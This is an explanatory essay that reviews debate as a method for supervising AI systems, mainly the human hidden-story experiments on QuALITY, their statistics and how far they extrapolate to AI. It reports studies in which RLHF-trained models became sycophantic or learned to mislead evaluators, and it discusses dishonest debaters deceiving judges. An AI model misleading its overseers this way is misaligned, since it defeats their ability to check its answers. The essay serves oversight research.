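# What human debates over a hidden text show about debate between AI systems

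## Debate as a way to check experts, and why it was tested with hidden texts

In research on AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two equally informed experts argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check by themselves. Two AI systems would argue, a person would pick the winner, and training would reward winning. Irving and his colleagues hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy.

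Dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to argue in ordinary language, so some of the evidence on debate comes from people. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue over short stories that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer more often after hearing two opposed debaters than after questioning a single expert, and the authors took this as evidence that debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Research on debate continues, some of it with public money. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

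### Why human approval is a weak check

An expert can know the truth and not report it. When a car owner asks a mechanic whether the gearbox needs replacing, the mechanic knows the answer, but the owner can't tell whether a confident "yes" is true. People who supervise AI systems face a version of this problem during training.

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. This process rewards true answers only to the extent that people approve of them. Michael and colleagues point out that when raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not its answers are true.

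There is evidence that this happens in practice. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in preference data from the AI company Anthropic that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if agreeable answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly, optimising against that reward model produces more of them.

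A model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and raters' approval doesn't separate the two. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) separates them by comparing training on an imperfect reward with training on a perfect one, which was given only for correct answers. Under the perfect reward, the model became more accurate without becoming much more convincing. Human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward. On a question-answering task, the model's explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

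Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Debate is one such method, distinctive in using a second expert with opposing interests to check the first.

### The debate game

In Irving and colleagues' version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

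Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would at first side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent gives up because it can't find another statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge has not heard everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the temperatures, the month of the year, or the option of Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows one path through it.

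The judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path because each agent has a motive to steer towards the most damaging objection. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot evaluate a strong player's opening move but can learn something about it by watching a strong opponent try to punish it. The comparison also implies that if the opponent is weak, a claim's survival is poor evidence that it is true.

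The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, an agent that says something false is easy to beat, so agents trained to win will learn to avoid falsehoods. If it is false, the same training rewards the agent that is better at deceiving the judge. Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an efficient algorithm replaces the human judge, but they said that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

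Two details of the proposal matter for the experiments that followed. The first is that the agents in the original game choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one side to be honest and the other to lie. They recommended assigning sides at random when people debate, because two people given the choice might both prefer to tell the truth. The second detail is that when a question depends on material too large to show the judge, the agents may reveal small pieces of it, which must be impossible to fake. Without such evidence, two people cannot usefully debate a question like whether a coin came up heads.

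### The need for an answer key

To find out whether judges of debates reach the truth, an experimenter has to know the truth, but debate is meant for questions that people cannot answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that oversight methods in general are hard to test because, by definition, people struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for them. Testing debate was also difficult in 2018 because most AI systems were worse than people at most things, so there were few systems more capable than the people supervising them.

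One way out is to choose questions that some people can answer and appoint judges who can't. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design of this kind called sandwiching, which tests whether an oversight method lifts non-experts to the level of existing experts. In her medical example, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of rubbish. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it, with no help from doctors or medical books. Clinicians assess the result only at the end. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups in ability.

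Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a relaxed form of the proposal that used existing answer keys in place of live experts. In one of their two tasks, reading comprehension, participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, they got 48.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. With the help of a chat assistant that was given the story, they got 76.8%. The published figure for people with no time limit was 93.5%.

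The five-minute limit made non-experts of ordinary readers, but not all of them. One of the five participants on this task scored 89% without the assistant, apparently by reading very fast. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person from the results because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. A time limit is therefore a fragile basis for a test, since a fast enough reader can overcome it.

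Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. They could not easily find AI systems that reasoned better than people, so the debaters' extra knowledge would stand in for better reasoning. They tried this with pictures of handwritten digits and an image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a digit, the classifier named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. For human players, they built a website on which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, describe it to a judge who cannot see it, and may each reveal a single pixel. They played it only informally, and reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game. They added that people could play something similar with a Wikipedia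 page and a limit of one quoted word.

### A new story for each question

That last suggestion is close to the hidden-passage design, in which the debaters can read a whole text but the judge sees only the parts they quote. The study at New York University applied this design to QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had built to test whether language models can understand long documents.

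QuALITY contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, including 285 stories, mostly science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Two groups of annotators then tried the questions. The first group read the text without a time limit, and their majority vote, combined with the writer's answer, determined the answer key. The second group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. The questions that most of the second group got wrong form a subset labelled HARD, which is about half of the dataset. On a sample of HARD questions, new readers with no time limit agreed with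 the answer key 89.1% of the time.

*L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests for language models, reprints one of the questions: "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he thought it would bring a reward, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. The reward is the correct option, according to the answer key. Someone who has not read the story has no way to know this, however clever or well educated they are.

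Michael and colleagues took HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories, kept those on which all the untimed annotators had agreed with the answer key, and dropped any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. They cut the four answer options to two: the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had most often picked as the best distractor. Before each debate, the judge stated how probable they thought each answer was. In 91% of debates, both probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so the judges usually started with little idea which answer was correct.

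Hidden texts also let researchers use the same judges repeatedly. A judge who decides ten debates about chemistry will have learned some chemistry by the tenth, which narrows the gap between judge and expert, but the same judge knows nothing about a new story. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story, and the same person could judge a debate on one story and argue about another. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that repeatable settings for such tests are hard to find, which is why reading comprehension became a common substitute.

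The judge does not have to rely entirely on the debaters' word, because the experiment's software marks verbatim excerpts from the story as certified quotes. These quotes serve the same purpose as the revealed pixel. A debater can still mislead the judge by quoting selectively or misinterpreting a quote, but cannot invent a line of the story.

Bowman and colleagues only limited reading time, but Michael and colleagues chose to hide the whole text. Some of the same researchers had earlier run short debates on QuALITY in which judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and debate had not significantly improved the judges' answers. Michael and colleagues suspected that those judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters, and so paid the debaters little attention. Judges without access to the story have to rely on the debaters.

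### What debate has to beat

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without hearing from any expert. The 48.6% that Bowman and colleagues measured is a direct-answering score. With a hidden story and two options, direct answering is effectively a random guess, and Michael and colleagues did not run it as a separate condition. Beating chance would have shown little, since almost any contact with someone who has read the story should help.

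Researchers introduced consultancy to compare debate with a setup in which the judge hears from an informed expert but no opponent. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, and the experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half of the time. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge can get as much text as in a debate. Researchers then compare judge accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge ends by favouring the answer marked correct. If accuracy is higher in debate, the natural explanation is the presence of an opponent.

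Consultancy also stands in for RLHF, where one person evaluates the output of one system that may know better. Michael and colleagues call it a worst-case variant. A consultant with the wrong answer sets out to deceive, whereas a model trained by RLHF may mislead only as a side effect of pleasing its raters, and it may be right much more than half of the time. Consultancy is therefore harder on the judge than present practice, and a procedure that beats it might keep only some of that advantage over an adviser who is usually right.

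Samuel Bowman, who worked on QuALITY, the sandwiching experiment and the debate study, wrote in the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that this research aims to use language models to answer factual questions "no human could otherwise answer." Most people could answer the debate study's questions if they had half an hour and a copy of the story. The study's judges lacked only the text, whereas the supervisors of a future AI system may be unable to follow its reasoning. The debaters were also mostly students, and the correct answers were already recorded. These differences raise the question of what debates between people over a hidden story can show about debate between AI systems.

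## What the human debate experiments found

In two earlier experiments, short debates on QuALITY did not improve judges' answers. Those failures affect how much one can conclude from the later success of Michael and colleagues, who changed several things at once.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 freelance writers to read stories in full and argue for one of two answers to each question. Writers could use up to 500 characters per argument and attach up to three excerpts from the story. They worked separately, so a judge saw two arguments that did not respond to each other.

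The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story in every condition. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the excerpts that the writers had picked for each side, and in a third they had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. On the remaining questions, excerpts also raised accuracy, and adding arguments again reduced the gain.

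Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although length was unrelated to which answer was right.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the trouble was that neither writer had to answer the other, which left misleading arguments unchallenged. Their second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added a round of rebuttals, in which ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The judges were the better half of 32 people who had done a pilot, and they had five minutes per judgement. (Michael and colleagues later gave the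 limit as 90 seconds for both experiments.) Judges could also abstain. The bonuses at first made it worth answering when a judge was at least 60% sure, and the researchers later raised that threshold to 75%.

Under the lower threshold, judges who had the story and excerpts but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Under the higher threshold, the two groups were wrong about equally often. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

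Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. Members of the research team read a sample of the stories and rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. The team had more doubts about the questions. Some were about things like a story's mood, where both answers were defensible but one was better, and the team thought such questions made reading comprehension an especially hard setting for debate.

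### What changed in the 2023 study

Besides the hidden story, Michael and colleagues point to two main differences that might explain why their debates worked when the earlier ones had not. Their judges could ask questions, and their debates had no fixed length, so a debater could never count on having the last word and getting away with a lie.

All three explanations are plausible, but no experiment here has varied them one at a time. The pilot debates offer a little evidence that letting the judge take part helps. In some of them, the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to stop. Those debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case already was, and the judge's basic confusions went unaddressed.

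The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best excerpts from it, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one. A second expert could help the judge mostly through the quotes they chose, and in the one-turn experiment it was the quotes that helped. The 2023 study had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, so it does not show how much the arguing itself contributed.

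### How a session worked

Nineteen people took part. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

The judge first read the question and the two answers and gave a probability for each. The two debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The researchers chose simultaneous openings after the pilots, partly because a dishonest debater who goes second can shape a false account around the honest debater's argument. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotes. The judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had submitted, because dishonest debaters often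 took longer and the delay might have revealed who they were.

On each turn, the judge could ask questions, demand a particular piece of evidence and state new probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge then either asked for another round or ended the debate, in which case the latest probabilities became the verdict. Consultancies worked the same way, but with one expert.

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their verdicts. Their incentive to be right was a leaderboard, which ranked them by their average score under this formula:

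log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops there scores log₂(0.5), or −1. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Before the deduction for length, a judge who puts 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.32. Judges get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

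The deduction discourages endless debates, which would eventually reveal the whole story and leave no information gap to study. It is small enough that judges usually benefit from continuing. For a judge at 90% confidence, another round is worthwhile if it raises their confidence by only two percentage points.

In one debate, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in a spy story called "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. According to the answer key, he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The opponent then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen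 car for others to find. After three rounds, the judge put 99% on the correct answer and ended the debate, for a score of log₂(0.99) − 0.15, or about −0.16.

A different judge questioned a consultant who argued for the wrong answer to the same question, relying on the same line about a disturbance. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side, the consultant mentioned that two Cubans had been arrested but left out the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the story's opening and its ending, but neither helped. After 11 rounds the judge gave the correct answer a 40% probability and stopped, for a score of log₂(0.4) − 0.55, or about −1.87. Stopping at the start would have scored better. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they show how an opponent can help but not how often that happens.

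### Results in the four conditions

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions of debate and consultancy, some with people as the experts and others with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. All the judges were human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
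| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points. With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, which may reflect how poorly GPT-4 argued.

Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the answer marked correct was in fact correct. They called it a toss-up about 10% of the time and leaned against it about 3% of the time. The estimate counts each toss-up as half right, and human debate fell 8.5 points short of it. Michael and colleagues add that the true ceiling may be higher, since people can sometimes guess which answer the question's author had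 in mind even when they disagree with it.

Debates were also shorter than consultancies. Michael and colleagues report that they were 68% as long, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round than consultants did, so debates contained only about 11% less text overall (calculated from the published averages). The reduction in evidence was larger, with judges seeing an average of 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies, so the amount of quotation cannot explain why judges did better in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because nobody has reason to believe them otherwise, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

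The judges' average scores were less impressive than their accuracies. Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better than −1, which they could have got by declaring 50–50 at the start and stopping there. They lost points partly to the penalty for length and partly to overconfidence. Over debates of the same length, a judge who said 84% every time and was right 84% of the time would have averaged about −0.77 (own calculation), compared with the real judges' −0.89.

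The same problem appears in the calibration figures, which measure how far judges' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. Human debate had the smallest calibration error for final verdicts, but when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale in all four conditions, which matters most to anyone who hopes to rely on the verdicts judges are surest of. At lower levels of confidence, they tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

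In consultancy, judges' accuracy depended heavily on whether the consultant was arguing for the right answer. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If half of the consultants had the right answer, as the design intended, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. Debate's advantage therefore comes from cases where a lone expert would have argued for the wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern was reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, probably because its false arguments were easy to spot.

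One reader of the study was puzzled that the 40% was so low. The reader reasoned that a dishonest consultant could say nothing and still succeed half the time, because the judge would have to guess. Michael explained that the judge knows which answer the consultant has been assigned to defend. A consultant who refuses to defend it looks dishonest, so the judge can pick the other answer.

### Where the judges went wrong

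Michael and colleagues went through every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong, with more than one tag where needed. The published percentages fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies (arithmetic). These were the main causes:

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
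| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question or answer key was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

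Michael and colleagues argue that mistakes in debates are easier to fix than mistakes in consultancies. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would address both cases. In 46%, the honest debater did not use helpful evidence from the story, which a better debater presumably would. In the typical consultancy mistake, the judge needed a passage that the consultant was hiding, and a better consultant would hide it more effectively.

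This is a sensible reading of the transcripts, but it rests on 11 debates and 13 consultancies. The researchers did the tagging themselves and had a stake in the distinction between fixable and unfixable errors. They did not test the proposed fixes. They also concede that whatever improves honest debaters is likely to improve dishonest ones too, so fewer mistakes by honest debaters may not lead to more correct verdicts.

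An analysis of wrong verdicts also misses a kind of failure that matters for debate. A dishonest debater might have won with a clever strategy but failed to think of it, and that session ends in a correct verdict. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that missed chances of this kind may account for some of their 84% accuracy. To find them, someone would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

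### How firm the ten-point difference is

The p-value for the difference between human debate and human consultancy is 0.04. If having an opponent made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 25. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is narrowly significant.

The accuracies correspond to 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debates and 71 out of 96 in consultancies, a difference of 10.5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points. (The counts and the interval are calculated from the published figures.) The data are therefore compatible with an opponent who adds almost nothing and with one who removes most of the errors. The statistical significance is also fragile, because the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06 if one more debate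 had ended in a wrong verdict.

That calculation treats every session as an independent draw from the same pool, but some people judged many more sessions than others, and the mix of judges differed between conditions. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that gives each judge their own skill level, which may also vary with the condition. The difference was still statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.0487). In that model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies (calculated from the published coefficients), so the estimated difference hardly changed.

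The sessions also shared stories, with an average of nearly three human debates per story. If some stories were much easier than others, the study would provide less information than the same number of independent sessions. Michael and colleagues checked for this by comparing the variation in verdicts within stories with the variation overall. The two were about equal, which is some reassurance, but the check is weak because there were so few sessions per story.

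The timing of the two conditions is a harder problem. The researchers began collecting human debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy condition in June and added GPT-4 in July. Participants joined and left during those months, and those who stayed got better at the task. When consultancies started, participants had practised judging debates a lot but had little experience of questioning a lone consultant. That would lower accuracy in consultancies for a reason unrelated to the missing opponent. But the consultants were also new to their role, and inexperienced liars are easier to catch, which would raise accuracy. Adjusting for each judge's skill doesn't show which effect was larger, because the statistical model doesn't include how practised a judge was at the time or who was arguing. Running both conditions side by side from the start would have avoided the problem.

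The number of comparisons is another concern. Four conditions can be paired in six ways, and the more pairs one tests, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. With a strict correction for six tests, a p-value would have to be below about 0.008 to be significant, and 0.04 and 0.0487 are both well above that. Michael and colleagues made no correction. Michael argues that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was their primary one, where they had expected a difference in advance. If so, no correction is needed. This is believable, since the researchers built consultancy as the baseline for debate, and few people would have cared about a difference between, for example, human debate and GPT-4 consultancy.

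### Whether the result is positive

The abstract calls debate "a promising approach" based on these figures. habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted the study to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, in November 2023. In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that readers should treat the result as negative, because the error bars were wide and only one of several possible comparisons was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. The critic thought academic incentives guaranteed that the authors would present any result as good news. The critic was not enthusiastic about debate but had still expected a bigger effect.

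The charge about incentives is the weakest part of the criticism. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some of the same researchers had published the two experiments described above and stated in the titles that debate had failed. The complaint about size is more serious.

Michael replied that he sincerely regarded the result as positive and believed his co-authors did too. He gave reasons why an experiment like theirs would understate the value of debate. The information gap was small, since the judge lacked access to only one short story, and he expects an opponent to help more when the gap is larger. Consultancy was a strong alternative to debate because a persistent judge could keep questioning the consultant until satisfied. The sample was small because each debate took about two person-hours, plus the work of training and supervising the participants.

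These points explain why a real benefit might look small in this study, but they don't show that the benefit is large. The study also couldn't test the prediction that the benefit grows with the gap, because it had only one size of gap. Michael has a fair point that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of consultancy, since judges could use extra rounds to improve their accuracy. But judges in consultancies used more rounds than judges in debates and were still less accurate.

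A second author replied that judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates by being more careful. As evidence, this author noted that the two of them, Michael and the second author, had been right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. From this the author guessed that careful judges could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%.

The two judges' record of 36 correct out of 36 is an unreliable guide to what other judges could do. Both had helped to design the experiment and knew well what kinds of questions and mistakes QuALITY contains, which is useful for guessing what a question's author had in mind. They were also picked out in hindsight as the best two of a larger group. Luck may have played a part, since a judge whose true accuracy was 92% would still get 36 in a row about one time in 20 (0.92^36 ≈ 0.05). Michael noted that the sample was small and that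 the pair did comparatively worse in the other conditions.

The two judges who were also running the study raised the overall accuracy for debate to 84%. Without their 36 debates, judges were right in 94 of 118, or about 80% (calculated here). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 74% for consultancy, which may include sessions that the same two people judged.

Taken alone, this experiment is best described as a modest positive result with a wide margin of error, and the true effect could be close to zero. The result is in the direction that the theory of debate predicts, and the estimate holds up after allowing for differences between judges. The judges' scores and calibration point the same way, but they come from the same sessions and so are not independent confirmation. Michael still described the result as evidence for debate in his October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on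 Debate*, but cautioned that it covered only one domain.

Later experiments have replaced the human debaters with language models, and their results are mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges without the debaters' information reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% for a naive baseline. Elasky and Nakasako tested AI judges on two sets of problems and found no meaningful improvement from debate over a matched form of consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat the baselines once the AI judge was capable enough.

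## The steps from human debates to claims about AI systems

Michael and colleagues measured a gain among people, most of them students, who argued over short science fiction. Turning that result into a claim about supervising AI systems takes at least five premises:

1. The second debater caused the gain. Judges did better in debate because a second expert argued against the first, and not because of chance, practice or some other difference between the procedures.
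2. A hidden text disadvantages the judge as superior ability would. Someone who lacks a story is in much the same position as someone who cannot match an AI system's reasoning.
3. Human debaters resemble AI debaters in skill, both when they defend the right answer and when they defend the wrong one.
4. The test questions resemble the questions on which people will need help.
5. Verdicts on assigned sides show what training would reward. If judges usually favour whichever debater has the right answer, then training a model to win debates would reward it for giving right answers.

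Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. The judges in the study had an information gap, which a quotation can close. People supervising a stronger AI system also face a capability gap, because the system reasons or persuades better than they do even with the same information. A quotation does little to help a judge who cannot follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw, and debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

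The premise about debaters must also hold for dishonest ones. If AI systems turn out to be much better than students at defending falsehoods and only slightly better at exposing them, the students' results overstate what debate can do. A few short passages usually settled the study's questions, but many questions about science or public policy have no such passages, and some have no agreed answer. Michael and colleagues also didn't train any models, so we can only guess how a debater would change in response to verdicts.

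### What each conclusion needs

People could draw at least four conclusions from the study, and the stronger ones need more of the premises.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | The authors' position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate helped human judges on this one task | 1 | Asserted |
| AI debaters would help on the same task | 1 and 3 | Expected once models argue better |
| Debate helps people supervise broadly superior systems on hard questions | 1 to 4 | Called promising |
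| Training on debate verdicts produces honest models | 1 to 5 | Hoped for |

Michael and colleagues claim outright only that debate helped on their task, a result they say they demonstrate "for the first time". They found no benefit with GPT-4 as the debater, but suggest that AI systems may soon argue well enough for debate to matter. For broadly superior systems, they write in the discussion that debate "should be a useful paradigm for scalable oversight", but in the next paragraph they say that their experiments address only a proxy for that question. They hope that a model trained by debating itself will learn not to make arguments it could refute. A year later, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that researchers were still quite far from training models to be robustly truthful.

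*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* is mostly careful in moving from human debates to claims about AI systems, but someone who reads only the title could easily conclude more than the paper claims.

The argument needs all five premises, and they can be unlikely to hold together even if each is likely on its own. Someone who thought each was 80% likely, and independent of the others, would give all five together a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). Even if all five hold, they establish only that training would reward true answers, not whether a model rewarded for true answers becomes honest or just good at predicting what judges will accept.

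In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI debaters argued over the same kind of hidden story, and human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. With this direct evidence, the result no longer has to be inferred from the performance of students. The claim about broadly superior systems still has to be inferred. The tests by Elasky and colleagues use code and logic instead of hidden stories, but they too need problems whose answers are known.

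### From expert level to beyond it

The claim about superior systems usually rests on sandwiching. In his talk, Michael argued that if debate raises non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using debate would get reliable superhuman performance.

In a medical version, people without training would judge debates between AI systems and reach advice as good as a clinician's. Clinicians would then judge debates between stronger systems and reach advice better than any clinician could give. The step from the first result to the second assumes that the benefit of debate depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters, and that the benefit stays the same when both are more capable.

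There is a reason to doubt this. A clinician can explain a diagnosis to a patient partly because generations of doctors have worked out how to put diagnoses into words. When a question is beyond every clinician, nobody has done that work, and there may be no explanation short enough for a debate. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry that a debater may be unable to briefly justify knowledge that comes from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition.

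The 2023 study is also an unusual sandwiching experiment, because people took the role of the AI system and the judges lacked only the text. It could therefore test whether debate makes up for not having read something, but not whether debate helps people reach answers that no person could reach unaided. The judges' accuracy also stayed below the estimated ceiling, so debate did not bring them fully to expert level.

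Repeating the test at several levels of ability would make the step to AI systems more credible. If debate helped children judge adults, laypeople judge specialists, and specialists judge the best people in their field, and the benefit did not shrink at higher levels, it would be reasonable to expect it to continue one level further. Kenton and colleagues made a small start by testing four AI judges of different strengths. The weakest did no better with debate than without it, even on hidden texts, so judges seem to need some minimum ability to benefit from a debate. Nobody knows whether the best human judges would meet that minimum in a debate between much more capable systems.

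### Whether the test resembles the target

In his book *Across the Boundaries*, which the essay *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls a general form of this problem the extrapolator's circle. Scientists often study one population because they cannot study the one they care about. For example, they give a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. The inference is sound only if rats and people are alike in the ways that matter. But checking this seems to require knowing how the chemical acts in people, and anyone who knew that would not need to study rats.

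Debate research has the same circularity problem. To know whether debates over hidden stories resemble debates between superhuman systems, researchers would need to know how the superhuman debates turn out, and in particular whether the honest side tends to win, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the story experiments.

Steel finds it unsatisfying to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The essay adds that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. The rule would not justify extrapolating from human debates to AI systems in any case, because there are obvious differences between a student with a story and a superhuman AI system.

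Steel's answer is to compare the two cases at the stages where they are most likely to differ, without tracing the whole process in the target. His example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but that is only a correlation, and testing it by experiment would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how rats, mice and people break the chemicals down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice were extremely effective at making the chemicals harmless, while rats and people were not, so rats were the better guide to people.

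A debate has stages too. The honest debater has to notice what is wrong with the other side's argument and state an objection that the judge can understand, and the judge has to give that objection its proper weight. Researchers can test each stage with AI systems that already outperform their judges in one field. For example, they can plant an error in an argument and see whether the opponent finds it and the judge accepts the correction. The judge's understanding of the objection is the stage most likely to differ for superhuman systems, so it most needs checking. Debates over hidden stories test this stage less than the others, because the objections are about plots and motives that any adult reader can follow.

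A test that differs from its target can still set a lower bound if the difference is known to make the measured effect smaller. One sign of damage from aflatoxins was weaker in rats than in human cells, so the essay suggests treating the effect in rats as a minimum for people. Michael argues similarly that debate should help more when the gap between judge and debaters is larger, which would make the ten-point gain a minimum. But a larger gap also gives a dishonest debater more to exploit, and we can't tell which effect is stronger without experiments on gaps of several sizes.

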